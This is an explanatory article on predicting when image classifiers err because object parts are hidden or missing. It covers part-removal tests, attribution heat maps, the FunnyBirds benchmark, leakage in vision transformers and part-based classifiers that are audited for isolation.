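# Predicting image classifier errors from missing object parts

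## What it means to predict an error from a missing part

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "Pomeranian" or "car wheel". Most classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of example pictures, so nobody has to write rules for telling a Pomeranian from a wheel. Much of the research uses ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

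A network that correctly labels one photograph of a Pomeranian may mislabel the next, in which a ball covers the dog's nose. Anyone can check by running the network on the new picture. It is harder to forecast the errors, which means using knowledge of what the network relies on to state, before the test, which of a thousand such pictures it will get wrong.

Forecasts are most useful to testers, because no test set covers every way an object can lose a part. Someone testing a driving system wants to know which half-hidden vehicles it will miss, and a factory engineer wants to know which incomplete products an inspection camera will pass. Operators of identity checks have the same problem with covered faces.

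### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every class. The label is the class with the highest logit. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with softmax, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the label.

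How a network turns pixels into logits depends on its type. In a convolutional network, most layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and responds strongly wherever the pixels under it fit its pattern. The network trained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has a first layer of 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, that run over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, and the filters of the next layer run over these maps. A value in an early layer therefore depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and only later layers combine evidence from distant regions of the image.

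*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a type of network that much of visual recognition now relies on, according to *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026). The network cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch, along with a code for its position, into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds one token that doesn't represent a patch. An operation called self-attention then updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, so any patch can affect any token from the first attention step onwards, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) notes. The network computes the logits from the final state of the extra token.

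In the early layers of a convolutional network, the activations at the nose's position come from the nose and its surroundings, whereas in a vision transformer they soon include information from the whole image.

### Parts, margins and flips

A semantic part is a region of an object that people have a name for, such as a nose, a wheel or a beak. A network may not divide an object into the same parts. An occluded part is hidden behind something, as when a ball covers a dog's nose. An absent part is missing from the object itself, because somebody removed it or because it was never there, as on a car without wheels. An occluder adds a new object to the image, whereas an absent part leaves a gap that has to be filled, and the choice of fill can change the classifier's prediction.

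The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. In symbols, for a picture $x$ with correct class $y$,

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

The classifier is wrong when the margin falls below zero. The part effect is how much the margin falls when one part is removed and the rest of the picture stays the same. The logits below are invented to show the arithmetic for the Pomeranian.

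| Invented logits | Whole picture | Nose covered |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian (correct) | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Keeshond, a similar breed | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Tennis ball | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| **Margin** | **2.5** | **0.8** |

The part effect of the nose is 1.7. If these three were the only classes, the probability of "Pomeranian" would fall from 92% to 66%, and the label would stay correct. A flip is a change from a correct label to a wrong one after an edit, so this edit does not cause a flip. In another invented picture, the dog stands in shadow and the margin starts at 1.2. The same part effect would lower the margin to −0.5, and the label would flip.

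A part's effect can also be negative, since a region of a picture can count against the correct class. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) shows pictures for which a few patches alone gave a more confident prediction than the full image.

### Representing a part, depending on it, needing it

"The network recognises dogs by their noses" can mean three things that people often confuse. It can mean that the network represents the nose, so that something in its internal activity indicates that a nose is there. One tests this by reading the internal activity. It can mean that the score depends on the nose, so that removing the nose changes the margin. One tests this by editing the picture and comparing scores. Or it can mean that the network needs the nose to label the picture correctly. Only this third meaning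 is a claim about errors, and one tests it by editing the picture and checking the label.

A network can represent a feature without using it in its answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a convolutional network on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The garment defined the class, but the digit always matched it in the training pictures, and digits are easier to learn. The network went by the digit, so it got 0% right on the worst-scoring group of test pictures, where digit and garment no longer matched. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the activity of the last convolutional layer recovered the garment with high accuracy. The paper does not extend this finding to its hardest case, in which photographs of cars and trucks replaced the garments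 and the digit was still a perfect cue.

The same gap appears with real object parts. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) examined a version of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, that had been retrained to detect objects. Annotators judged what each of the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer responded to. Separately, the researchers switched off one filter at a time and recorded how far the score of the object's class fell. For an average class, about 18 filters responded to a semantic part and about 9 contributed strongly to the score, but only about 4 did both. So about 14 filters responded to a part of the object but individually added little to the score for its class. The filters outside the influential 9 still mattered collectively. Switching them all off lowered the average score of 69.2 by 28.8 points,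 compared with 48.6 points for switching off the 9.

*Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018) found a similar split in a network that identifies faces. It traced the network's final decision to only some of the shape and texture features in a late layer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat it as a general principle that decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. They also warn that when a component is switched off, later components can partly compensate for the loss, so the measured effect reflects the response of the rest of the network as well as the component's own contribution.

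A network can also depend on a part without needing it, because a picture often holds more evidence than the network requires. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet pictures into 49 squares and searched for sufficient sets (also called minimal sufficient explanations), the smallest groups of squares that on their own give at least 90% of the confidence of the whole picture. A photograph of a goldfinch had three, in different regions of the image. Covering one of those regions may lower the score, but the network can still get the label right from the others. For 80% of the pictures, there was a sufficient set of ten squares or fewer, about a fifth of the image. How many separate sets a typical picture has is less clear, because the paper's figures disagree. It reports an average of about two that share no square, but its breakdown by picture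 shows just one for 79% of pictures.

Some networks also lose confidence gradually. Jiang and colleagues removed squares one at a time from sufficient sets and counted the reduced sets that kept at least half of the full picture's confidence. They found an average of 7,268 such sets for Swin-T, a transformer, and 297 for ResNet50, an older convolutional network. In the transformer, many squares contributed to the confidence, but no single square was essential.

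Removing a dog's nose can change the label even when a sufficient set of pixels lies elsewhere in the picture, because the other remaining pixels can change the label that the sufficient set would produce alone. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives an example in which adding ten pixels to a sufficient set changed the label. The paper distinguishes sufficient sets from contrastive ones, the features whose alteration changes the decision. A part that the network needs belongs with the contrastive features. Whether the network needs a part also depends on the picture. It may need the nose in a dim frontal portrait but not when the whole dog is in view.

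### The grey square and the masked dogs

Testing a network by covering parts of a picture owes much to Zeiler and Fergus, who wanted to know whether a classifier finds the object or just uses its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. They also recorded the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

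In one of their three published examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the map's activity fell, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the label became "tennis ball". Representation, dependence and need all concern the same region here, the face. The wrong label named another object in the scene rather than a similar breed.

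In the other two pictures, the strongest map and the classifier's output depended on different things. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct label, "car wheel", was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classifier's output depended on the dog. Someone who used only the strongest map to choose what to cover would have covered the wrong thing in both pictures.

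These examples show that covering a region can change a label, but three illustrations do not establish how often this happens. The square also followed a regular path over the image that ignored the outlines of parts. A square over the Pomeranian's face hides the eyes, nose and mouth together, so the change in label cannot be attributed to any one of them.

In a separate experiment that did isolate the parts, Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the network treats the same part alike in different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the left eye in all of them, then the right eye, then the nose, and, for comparison, random places on the dog. For each picture, they subtracted the feature values after masking from those before and kept only the sign of each difference. They then measured how often the signs differed between each pair of dogs. A low rate means that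 masking the same part, such as the nose, tends to raise the same features and lower the same features in different dogs.

In the fifth layer, the scores were 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random places. The scores for the eyes are clearly lower than the random score. The difference is less convincing for the nose, because its range overlaps with that of the random masks, both having a stated uncertainty of 0.017. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared, with scores of 0.068 to 0.069 for the three parts and 0.073 for random places. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds.

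This experiment provides evidence about representation from five pictures. It reports no labels, so we can't tell whether the network misclassified any dog with its nose masked. It also reports no scores, so we can't calculate a margin. When Zeiler and Fergus published the paper at a conference in 2014, they kept the grey-square experiment but left out the masked dogs.

The impression that networks know dogs by their eyes and noses came partly from the paper's images of what excites individual filters, some of which exaggerate those features. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues later argued that such impressions rest on a few strong responses. They checked AlexNet's filters against a whole set of pictures with labelled parts and found reasonably reliable detectors for 34 of 105 parts, mostly large ones such as torsos or distinctive ones such as wheels. The filters represented some parts poorly,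 including eyes. To test directly how much the network depends on each part, they also blacked it out and measured the average fall in the score for the object's class. The importance of a part varied by class, and the torso mattered a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs.

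## Finding which parts a network depends on

To predict errors, a tester must first measure how much the network's score depends on each part. Researchers do this by removing parts from pictures, adding up a heat map's values inside each part's outline, or switching off units inside the network. Removing parts usually takes the least work, while switching off units takes the most because somebody must first work out what each unit responds to.

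### Removing one part at a time

The tester runs the network on a whole picture, replaces the pixels inside the outline of one part, runs the network again and records how far the score fell. Then the tester restores that part and removes the next one. A picture with five parts takes six runs. The procedure requires part outlines and the network's scores but no access to its weights, so it also works on a commercial system that returns scores. The importance of part $j$ for a class is the average fall,

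$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\left(s_i - s_i^{\,j}\right),$$

where $I$ is the set of pictures that show the part, $s_i$ is the score of the correct class for the whole picture $i$, and $s_i^{\,j}$ is the score once the part is gone.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used this formula when they blacked out parts. Their outlines came from PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked object parts pixel by pixel. After merging some parts and dropping the smallest and rarest, they had 105 parts in 16 classes. The important parts differed even between similar objects. They were doors and wheels for cars, but windows for buses. The researchers offer two explanations. The network seems to depend more on parts that are usually visible, and the wheels of buses are often hidden in these photographs. It also seems to depend more on parts that vary little within a class,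 such as a horse's torso, than on parts that vary a lot, such as a dog's.

Few datasets have good outlines of object parts. PartImageNet supplies part masks for ImageNet photographs, but CUB-200-2011, a popular collection of bird photographs, marks each part with a single point. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, point out that researchers who use it have to guess the part's extent by placing a box of fixed size around the point. A box around a beak may include part of the head, and removing it would then measure how much the network depends on more than the beak.

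Even with perfect outlines, the fall in score can be misleading. In the PASCAL-Part experiment, the score fell much more for parts that were larger on average, with a correlation of 0.87. The network may depend on large parts, or a large black patch may simply destroy more of the picture. A control edit of the same size and kind, made where there is no part of interest, helps to separate these explanations. The black patch also keeps the part's silhouette, so a blacked-out wheel is still round. Other fills cause other problems. A change in the answer caused by the fill rather than the loss of the part is called missingness bias, which a later section discusses.

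Another problem is that most studies record only the score of the correct class. In the invented Pomeranian example, covering the nose lowered the correct logit by 1.9 but its margin over the rival breed by only 1.7, because the rival's logit fell as well. The difference between the two drops could be much larger for classes that share a part. The network computes every logit anyway, so a tester who wants to forecast errors can record the margin without running the network again.

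Removing parts one at a time also hides redundancy, where several different sets of parts are each sufficient. If either the eyes or the nose is enough to identify a dog, removing just one changes little, so both look unimportant, even though the network may misclassify a picture that lacks both. Removing parts in groups solves this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, from 32 for five parts to 1,024 for ten.

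### Adding up a heat map inside each outline

A heat map, or attribution map, assigns each pixel a number for its contribution to the score. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, starts with a black image and changes it into the photograph in small steps. At each step it computes how sensitive the score is to each pixel, then uses these sensitivities to divide the total change in score among the pixels. RISE hides random areas of the picture thousands of times and gives higher values to pixels that were visible when the score stayed high. To get a number for a part, the tester adds up the values inside its outline, usually widened by a few pixels to include the edge.

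Integrated Gradients requires access to the network's weights, whereas RISE needs only its scores. Both take more computing than removing the parts directly. Integrated Gradients typically needs between 32 and 200 passes through the network in each direction, and a standard RISE setting uses 6,000 masks. According to *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a slow method such as RISE would take about 50 hours for 2,500 pictures on a data-centre graphics processor, or more than a minute per picture. Getting a number for each part from a heat map still requires outlines of the parts. However, a heat map covers the whole picture, so it can reveal a dependence on the background or on a region that nobody thought to outline.

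A part's total only estimates how much the network depends on that part. Large parts tend to have larger totals because they contain more pixels. An invisible change to a picture can also alter the heat map drastically while the prediction stays the same, a known problem that *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) takes as its starting point. Finally, the evidence that a map attributes to a part may come from elsewhere in the image, a problem called leakage that the next section covers.

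*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) compared several ways of ranking parts on PartImageNet photographs. It measured how well each ranking matched the effects of actually removing the parts, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated Gradients scored 0.29 and RISE 0.30. Covering each part directly scored 0.48, though Lei You notes that this method has an advantage because it closely resembles the test. Averaging a part's effect over every combination of the other parts scored 0.43. The extra runs this requires brought no gain over covering each part directly, but the test removed only one part at a time, so detecting redundancy between parts could not raise a method's score.

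### FunnyBirds, a benchmark with removable parts

Removing the beak from a photographed bird leaves a gap unlike anything in the training pictures. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by generating birds with 3D graphics. Their dataset, FunnyBirds, has 50 invented species, with 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. Every bird has the same neutral body, which always stays in place, and five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The team modelled 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails, which allow 2,592 combinations, and picked 50 at random as the species. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary from picture to picture. A human expert labelled 97.4% of the test pictures correctly.

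The researchers removed between zero and five randomly chosen parts from the bird in each picture in half of the training set. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so the training target divides the probability equally among all species that have the remaining parts. Because the training data include incomplete birds, a fall in score on a test picture with a missing beak reflects the loss of the beak and not the unfamiliar look of the gap. The researchers also checked that the networks did no better than guessing when all of a bird's parts were removed.

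The falls in score provide a reference ranking of the five parts for each picture. The single-deletion score measures how closely an explanation method reproduces that ranking:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n.$$

Here $N$ is the number of test pictures and $\rho_n$ is Spearman's rank correlation, for picture $n$, between the method's importance values and the drops in the correct class's logit. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means no correlation on average, and 0 means the method ranks the parts in reverse order. The following numbers are invented.

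| Invented example | Fall in logit when removed | Heat map total |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| Wings | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| Tail | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Eyes | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Feet | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The heat map ranks the most important part, the beak, third and swaps the eyes with the feet. The rank correlation is still 0.6, which gives a score of 0.8 for this picture.

In the original study, Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, 21 of which produced importance values that they could rank. Average scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.79. The best result, for RISE on a vision transformer, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. On ResNet-50, five general-purpose methods scored between 0.53 and 0.59, barely better than a random order. RISE dropped to 0.56 there, so a method that works on one network may fail on another.

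Some networks produce an explanation as part of their normal operation. BagNet, which scores small patches of the picture separately and combines the results, reached 0.76. The researchers suggest that its structure suits heat maps because it processes regions more independently. ProtoPNet, which compares patches with stored examples from the training pictures, scored 0.24, so its ranking tended to be the reverse of the real one. About a quarter of the test patches it highlighted touched no bird part.

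The researchers conclude that all the methods were weak at ranking parts by importance. They note that this may not be entirely due to the heat maps, since one number per part may be too simple to describe how a network combines parts. The same methods were much better at picking out a group of important parts. With Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, keeping only the parts marked as important preserved the prediction in 94% of pictures, and removing them changed it in 88%. For forecasting errors, heat maps may therefore be better at identifying the group of parts a network needs than the single part whose loss would do the most damage.

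Results from 2025 and 2026 show little progress in ranking the parts. A network designed to be interpretable scored 0.72 in *SIC* (2025), below BagNet. *ConEx* (2026) reports 0.64 on ResNet-50 for a method that builds its heat maps from named concepts, higher than the five other methods it tested. In November 2026, Myana and colleagues tested six methods on three networks. Two of the methods scored below 0.5 on ResNet-50. Their own method came first or second on each network, but it didn't rank the parts much better than the older methods did.

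| Single-deletion scores of general-purpose methods | ResNet-50 | VGG16, an older convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues (2023) | 0.53–0.59 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.51–0.79 |
| *ConEx* (2026) | 0.54–0.64 | – | – |
| Myana and colleagues (2026) | 0.44–0.62 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.65–0.78 |

Many of the differences between methods are too small to matter. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the same networks, single-deletion scores shifted by up to 0.03. The measurement itself seems reliable, since Lei You repeated the RISE test on all three networks and came within 0.005 of the published scores.

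Lei You also used FunnyBirds to test how much a ranking of parts depends on how the parts are removed. The size of the score change after clean removal had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the benchmark's reference, which also uses clean removal. When the gap was filled from the surrounding pixels or with background texture, the correlation fell to 0.32. A method that compares the pictures with and without the part while gradually revealing both reached 0.41, RISE 0.30 and Integrated Gradients 0.27. The drop may be partly because training on FunnyBirds includes cleanly missing parts but not these other fills. Still, a ranking measured with one fill is weak evidence about pictures in which the part disappears in another way.

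FunnyBirds is a limited guide to real classifiers. The birds are simple cartoons, and most classifiers do not train on objects with parts deliberately removed. The reference ranking also assumes that each part acts alone, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of a real network. A method that correctly detects redundancy between parts could therefore lose points.

### Switching off internal units

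The most laborious procedure looks for the units inside a network that respond to a part, and then disables them. It requires full access to the network, because the tester has to read and change its internal activity. It also requires marked parts, or people to judge what each unit responds to. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues proceeded as follows with AlexNet:

1. They ran the network on pictures of objects and recorded every place where a filter's response peaked.
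2. They trained a small statistical model to turn each peak into a box around the presumed part, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the box around the real part.
3. They searched for the combination of filters that detected each part best, and counted the part as "emerged" if the combination reached an average precision of 30%. This measure rewards detectors that find many instances with few false alarms.
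4. Separately, they switched off one filter at a time and applied the formula for removed parts to the falls in score.

The 34 parts that emerged are about 32% of the 105. For step 4, the researchers called a filter discriminative if its effect was more than twice the standard deviation across all 256 filters in the layer. Annotators judged each filter by the ten pictures of each class that activated it most, which took 4,096 questions for one layer of one small network. By these judgements, 40% of the discriminative filters responded to a semantic part, compared with 7% of all filters. At an earlier stage of the work, Gonzalez Garcia (2016) gave different figures in the abstract of a June 2016 talk, reporting that about 25% of parts emerged and about 60% of discriminative filters matched a part.

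The 40% figure shows that parts matter to this network, but most of the discriminative filters responded to something else. About 30% responded to other recognisable things, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together, and 4% responded to the background. Annotators found no consistent pattern for another 18%. A forecast that covers only named parts therefore leaves out much of what these filters contribute.

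A network may not depend on a part even if one of its filters detects it, since most of the filters that responded to parts had little effect on their own. Some of the detection may also come from the researchers' tools, since the average precision of the best single filters fell from 19.0% to 6.1% without the model that adjusted the boxes.

Switching off a filter also does not show whether the network depends on a particular part, because few filters respond to only one part. When the researchers ignored false alarms and counted a part as detected if a combination of filters found at least half of its instances, 71 of the 105 parts passed, but many of these combinations also responded frequently to other regions. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Disabling it removes all of these responses, so a fall in the score cannot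 show which one mattered.

Well-detected parts tended to be the ones whose removal lowered the score most, with a correlation of 0.65. But larger parts were easier to detect (a correlation of 0.7 with size) and more damaging to remove (0.87). After controlling for size, the correlation calculated from these rounded figures is only about 0.1. How well a part is detected in this network therefore adds little to what its size already indicates about how much the network depends on it.

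Newer methods often represent a concept as a pattern of activity across many units instead of a single filter. *ConEx* finds examples of a concept such as "yellow beak" with a program that outlines whatever a text prompt names, which greatly reduces the need for hand-drawn outlines. The concept's pattern is the network's average activity on these examples minus its average activity on other image segments. This method yielded 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. To measure how much the network depends on a concept, *ConEx* uses the pattern to locate the concept in an image, blanks out that region, and measures the relative fall in the class probability.

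### Dependence on texture, colour and shape

All these procedures assume that the features a network uses correspond to the parts people identify. If a network recognises dogs by their fur, covering the nose will barely change the score, and a forecast based on noses will fail. Removing parts can even hide this problem, because the torso usually shows more fur than any other part, so a network that depends on fur may appear to depend on torsos.

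For years, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks depend mainly on texture, an idea popularised by a 2019 experiment. Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and recorded which object the network named. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that this design favoured texture. The texture filled the background as well as the object and included colours and bits of outline. The people in the experiment, by contrast, answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes. More fundamentally, a network's choice between two conflicting cues does not show how well it would do without one of them.

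Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks labelled the altered pictures. The table shows a selection of the results, with accuracy as a share of the accuracy on the original pictures.

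| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet, convolutional | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

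Disrupting local shape did by far the most damage to every network. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the larger squares are about 75 pixels wide and can hold a whole eye or nose, while the smaller ones are about 37 pixels wide and will cut through many parts. The pattern fits a network that depends more on part-sized shapes than on their arrangement, which is encouraging for forecasts based on parts. But the study did not test named parts, and the shapes could equally be fragments that have no name. The same ResNet50 design kept 62% of its accuracy with a modern training recipe, instead of 28%, so a part ranking measured on one version of a network may not hold for the next.

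The comparison between shape and texture is uneven. When Burgert and colleagues checked their edits, shuffling the small squares left about 18% of the shape information by their measures, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparison left about 52% of the texture information. Networks may have coped better with the loss of texture partly because the filter removed less of it. They acknowledge that their edits reduce each kind of information without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial edges.

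The features a network depends on also vary with the kind of image it classifies. The researchers trained ResNet50 networks on five datasets in each of three fields. For everyday photographs, including a dataset of cat and dog breeds, shape mattered most and smoothing the texture had little effect, which is evidence against the idea that such networks recognise dogs mainly by their fur. Medical networks generally lost the most accuracy when colour was removed, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Networks for satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture than the other networks did, perhaps because fields and residential areas look more like patterns than objects with parts, so there is little in them for a forecast based on parts to use.

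The background needs a separate check, such as keeping the object and replacing the scene behind it, as the ImageNet-9 dataset does. Lei You counted a network as dependent on a picture's background if a new background changed the label or lowered the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. Automated agents can also search for dependences that nobody has listed, and a later section describes the results.

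### Which procedure to use

Removing parts is the natural default for predicting errors, because the test images will also have parts covered or missing. The other methods are most useful for deciding what to remove.

| Situation | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|
| Part outlines exist and the network returns scores | Remove each part, record the margin, and repeat with at least one other fill |
| Several parts could each identify the object | Also remove parts in pairs and larger groups |
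| Nobody knows which regions matter, or no outlines exist | Use a heat map to find candidate regions, then outline and remove them |
| The tester has the weights and wants to know how the network processes a part | Find the units that respond to the part and switch them off, then confirm the result by removing the part from the picture |
| The classes differ mainly in material, colour or setting | Weaken texture, colour and shape in turn and swap backgrounds before measuring any parts |

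## Checking that a part's evidence comes from that part

A network's activity at one part's position can also hold information about other parts, a problem called leakage. Suppose an explanation attributes 40% of the evidence for "goldfinch" to the beak. If some of that evidence is actually information about the wings, it remains when the beak is covered, so covering the beak will hurt the score less than the explanation suggests.

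Leakage distorts explanations based on internal activity at a part's position, such as those given by part-based classifiers and some heat maps. It does not distort the part effect, which does not rely on any assumption about where the evidence is inside the network.

### How information about the wings reaches the beak

In a vision transformer, the mixing happens in every layer. Leaving out some details, it works as follows:

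1. At the start, the token for a beak patch depends only on that patch's pixels and position.
2. From each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three lists of numbers.
3. The layer compares the beak token's query with the keys of all tokens. Softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, so more weight for one patch means less for the others, as *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) points out.
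4. The layer adds up all the values, multiplied by these weights, and adds the result to the beak token.

If a wing patch receives any weight in step 4, the beak token now contains information about the wing.

The effect builds up over the layers. In an invented example, a picture has only two tokens, beak and wing, and each layer replaces each token with a mix of 80% itself and 20% the other. The beak token is 20% wing after one layer, 32% after two and 39% after three. After twelve layers it is almost exactly half wing. An explanation based on the last layer would still attribute the whole token to the beak.

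Covering the beak with grey doesn't keep out information from the wings. The grey patches also become tokens, and they take in that information just as the beak's tokens did.

According to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), patches on nearly uniform regions of a picture can carry information about the class of the whole image. The usual remedy is to train the network with register tokens, extra tokens where it can store such information instead, but these may not be enough in larger networks.

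### The isolation audit

Tomczyk and colleagues designed a test for any classifier that explains its decisions through image regions. It uses the classifier's own regions $R_1, \ldots, R_N$ and the evidence $e_n$ that the classifier reports for region $R_n$ when it processes the whole image. The first half of the test measures accuracy. The tester runs each region through the network separately, deleting the tokens of all other patches, and uses the results to classify the image. The tester then retrains the last layers under the same restriction to measure how much of the lost accuracy the design can recover.

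The second half edits pixels. Let $a_n$ be the evidence that the classifier reports for $R_n$ once the tester has removed every other region, and $b_n$ the evidence it reports once the tester has removed only $R_n$. Two ratios summarise the leakage:

$$\text{cross-part conflation} = \frac{|a_1 - e_1| + \dots + |a_N - e_N|}{|e_1| + \dots + |e_N|}, \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{|b_1| + \dots + |b_N|}{|e_1| + \dots + |e_N|}.$$

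Conflation is the share of a part's evidence that changes when the other parts disappear. Retained evidence is the share that remains when the part itself disappears. Both should be close to zero. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented evidence | Whole picture | Other parts removed | This part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Wings | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Tail | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

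The changes in the third column add up to 2.0 out of 8.0, so conflation is 25%. The last column adds up to 5.6, so retained evidence is 70%. The beak still gets 80% of its credit when no beak is present, so that credit is not a reliable basis for forecasting errors.

Tomczyk and colleagues audited five part-based classifiers built on vision transformers, including a transformer version of ProtoPNet. They also tested SOP, which already encodes groups of features separately, and their own model, IsoPartFormer. The table gives results for the CUB bird photographs, with mean colour as the fill. The last column is the rank correlation, on 200 test pictures, between each part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it.

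| | Normal accuracy | Regions isolated | After retraining | Conflation | Retained evidence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Model by Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
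| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% with full attention | – | 91.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

The five part-based classifiers lost 33 to 82 percentage points under isolation. Across three fills (mean colour, blur and noise), they retained 62 to 108% of a part's evidence after its removal. A figure above 100% means the total evidence grew when the parts were removed.

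Networks trained on whole birds may fail on fragments, but several controls suggest that this does not explain the whole accuracy drop. When the researchers passed the whole image through as one "isolated" region, the model by Zhu and colleagues kept its published 89.2%, so the procedure itself does not lower accuracy. SOP lost only 5 points. Even after retraining, which lets a network adapt to fragments, three of the five models remained at least 28 points below their normal accuracy. Unfamiliarity with fragments still matters, since cutting the bird into five arbitrary chunks, unrelated to the model's parts, lowered the accuracy of the model by Zhu and colleagues to 64.3%. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore warn against treating the size of the drop as the share of the decision that leaks.

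Each of the pixel measures can mislead on its own. SOP has little conflation, but its feature groups overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups removes hardly any pixels from the one under test. Its rank correlation of 0.04 is the worst in the table. ProtoViT's conflation is probably low because its regions cover only 16% of the image and the formula leaves the remaining 84% in place. Retained evidence also depends on the fill. IsoPartFormer, which cannot leak between parts, retained 5.9% with a mean-colour fill but 18.8% with blur, because a blurred part keeps its colours.

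### A classifier built from isolated parts

IsoPartFormer finds the object, divides it into up to six parts without human labels, and passes each part through the transformer separately. It also computes a term for every pair of parts (15 pairs for six parts), using only the pixels of those two parts. Each class's logit is exactly the sum of its part terms and pair terms.

Because no term depends on the pixels of any other part, the effect of a removal follows from the explanation by arithmetic. Let $t$ be the term of the part, $P$ the sum of the terms of all pairs that include it, and $Q$ the sum of the other pair terms. Removing the part lowers the logit by

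$$t + P - \frac{m - m'}{m'}\,Q,$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the numbers of pairs before and after. The first two pieces are the terms that disappear. The third is a correction, because the model averages over pairs and the remaining ones gain weight when there are fewer of them. On 500 pictures, this formula came within 0.015 of the measured change, against an average effect of 2.7. A tester who applies it to every class gets the new margin, and with it a forecast of the label.

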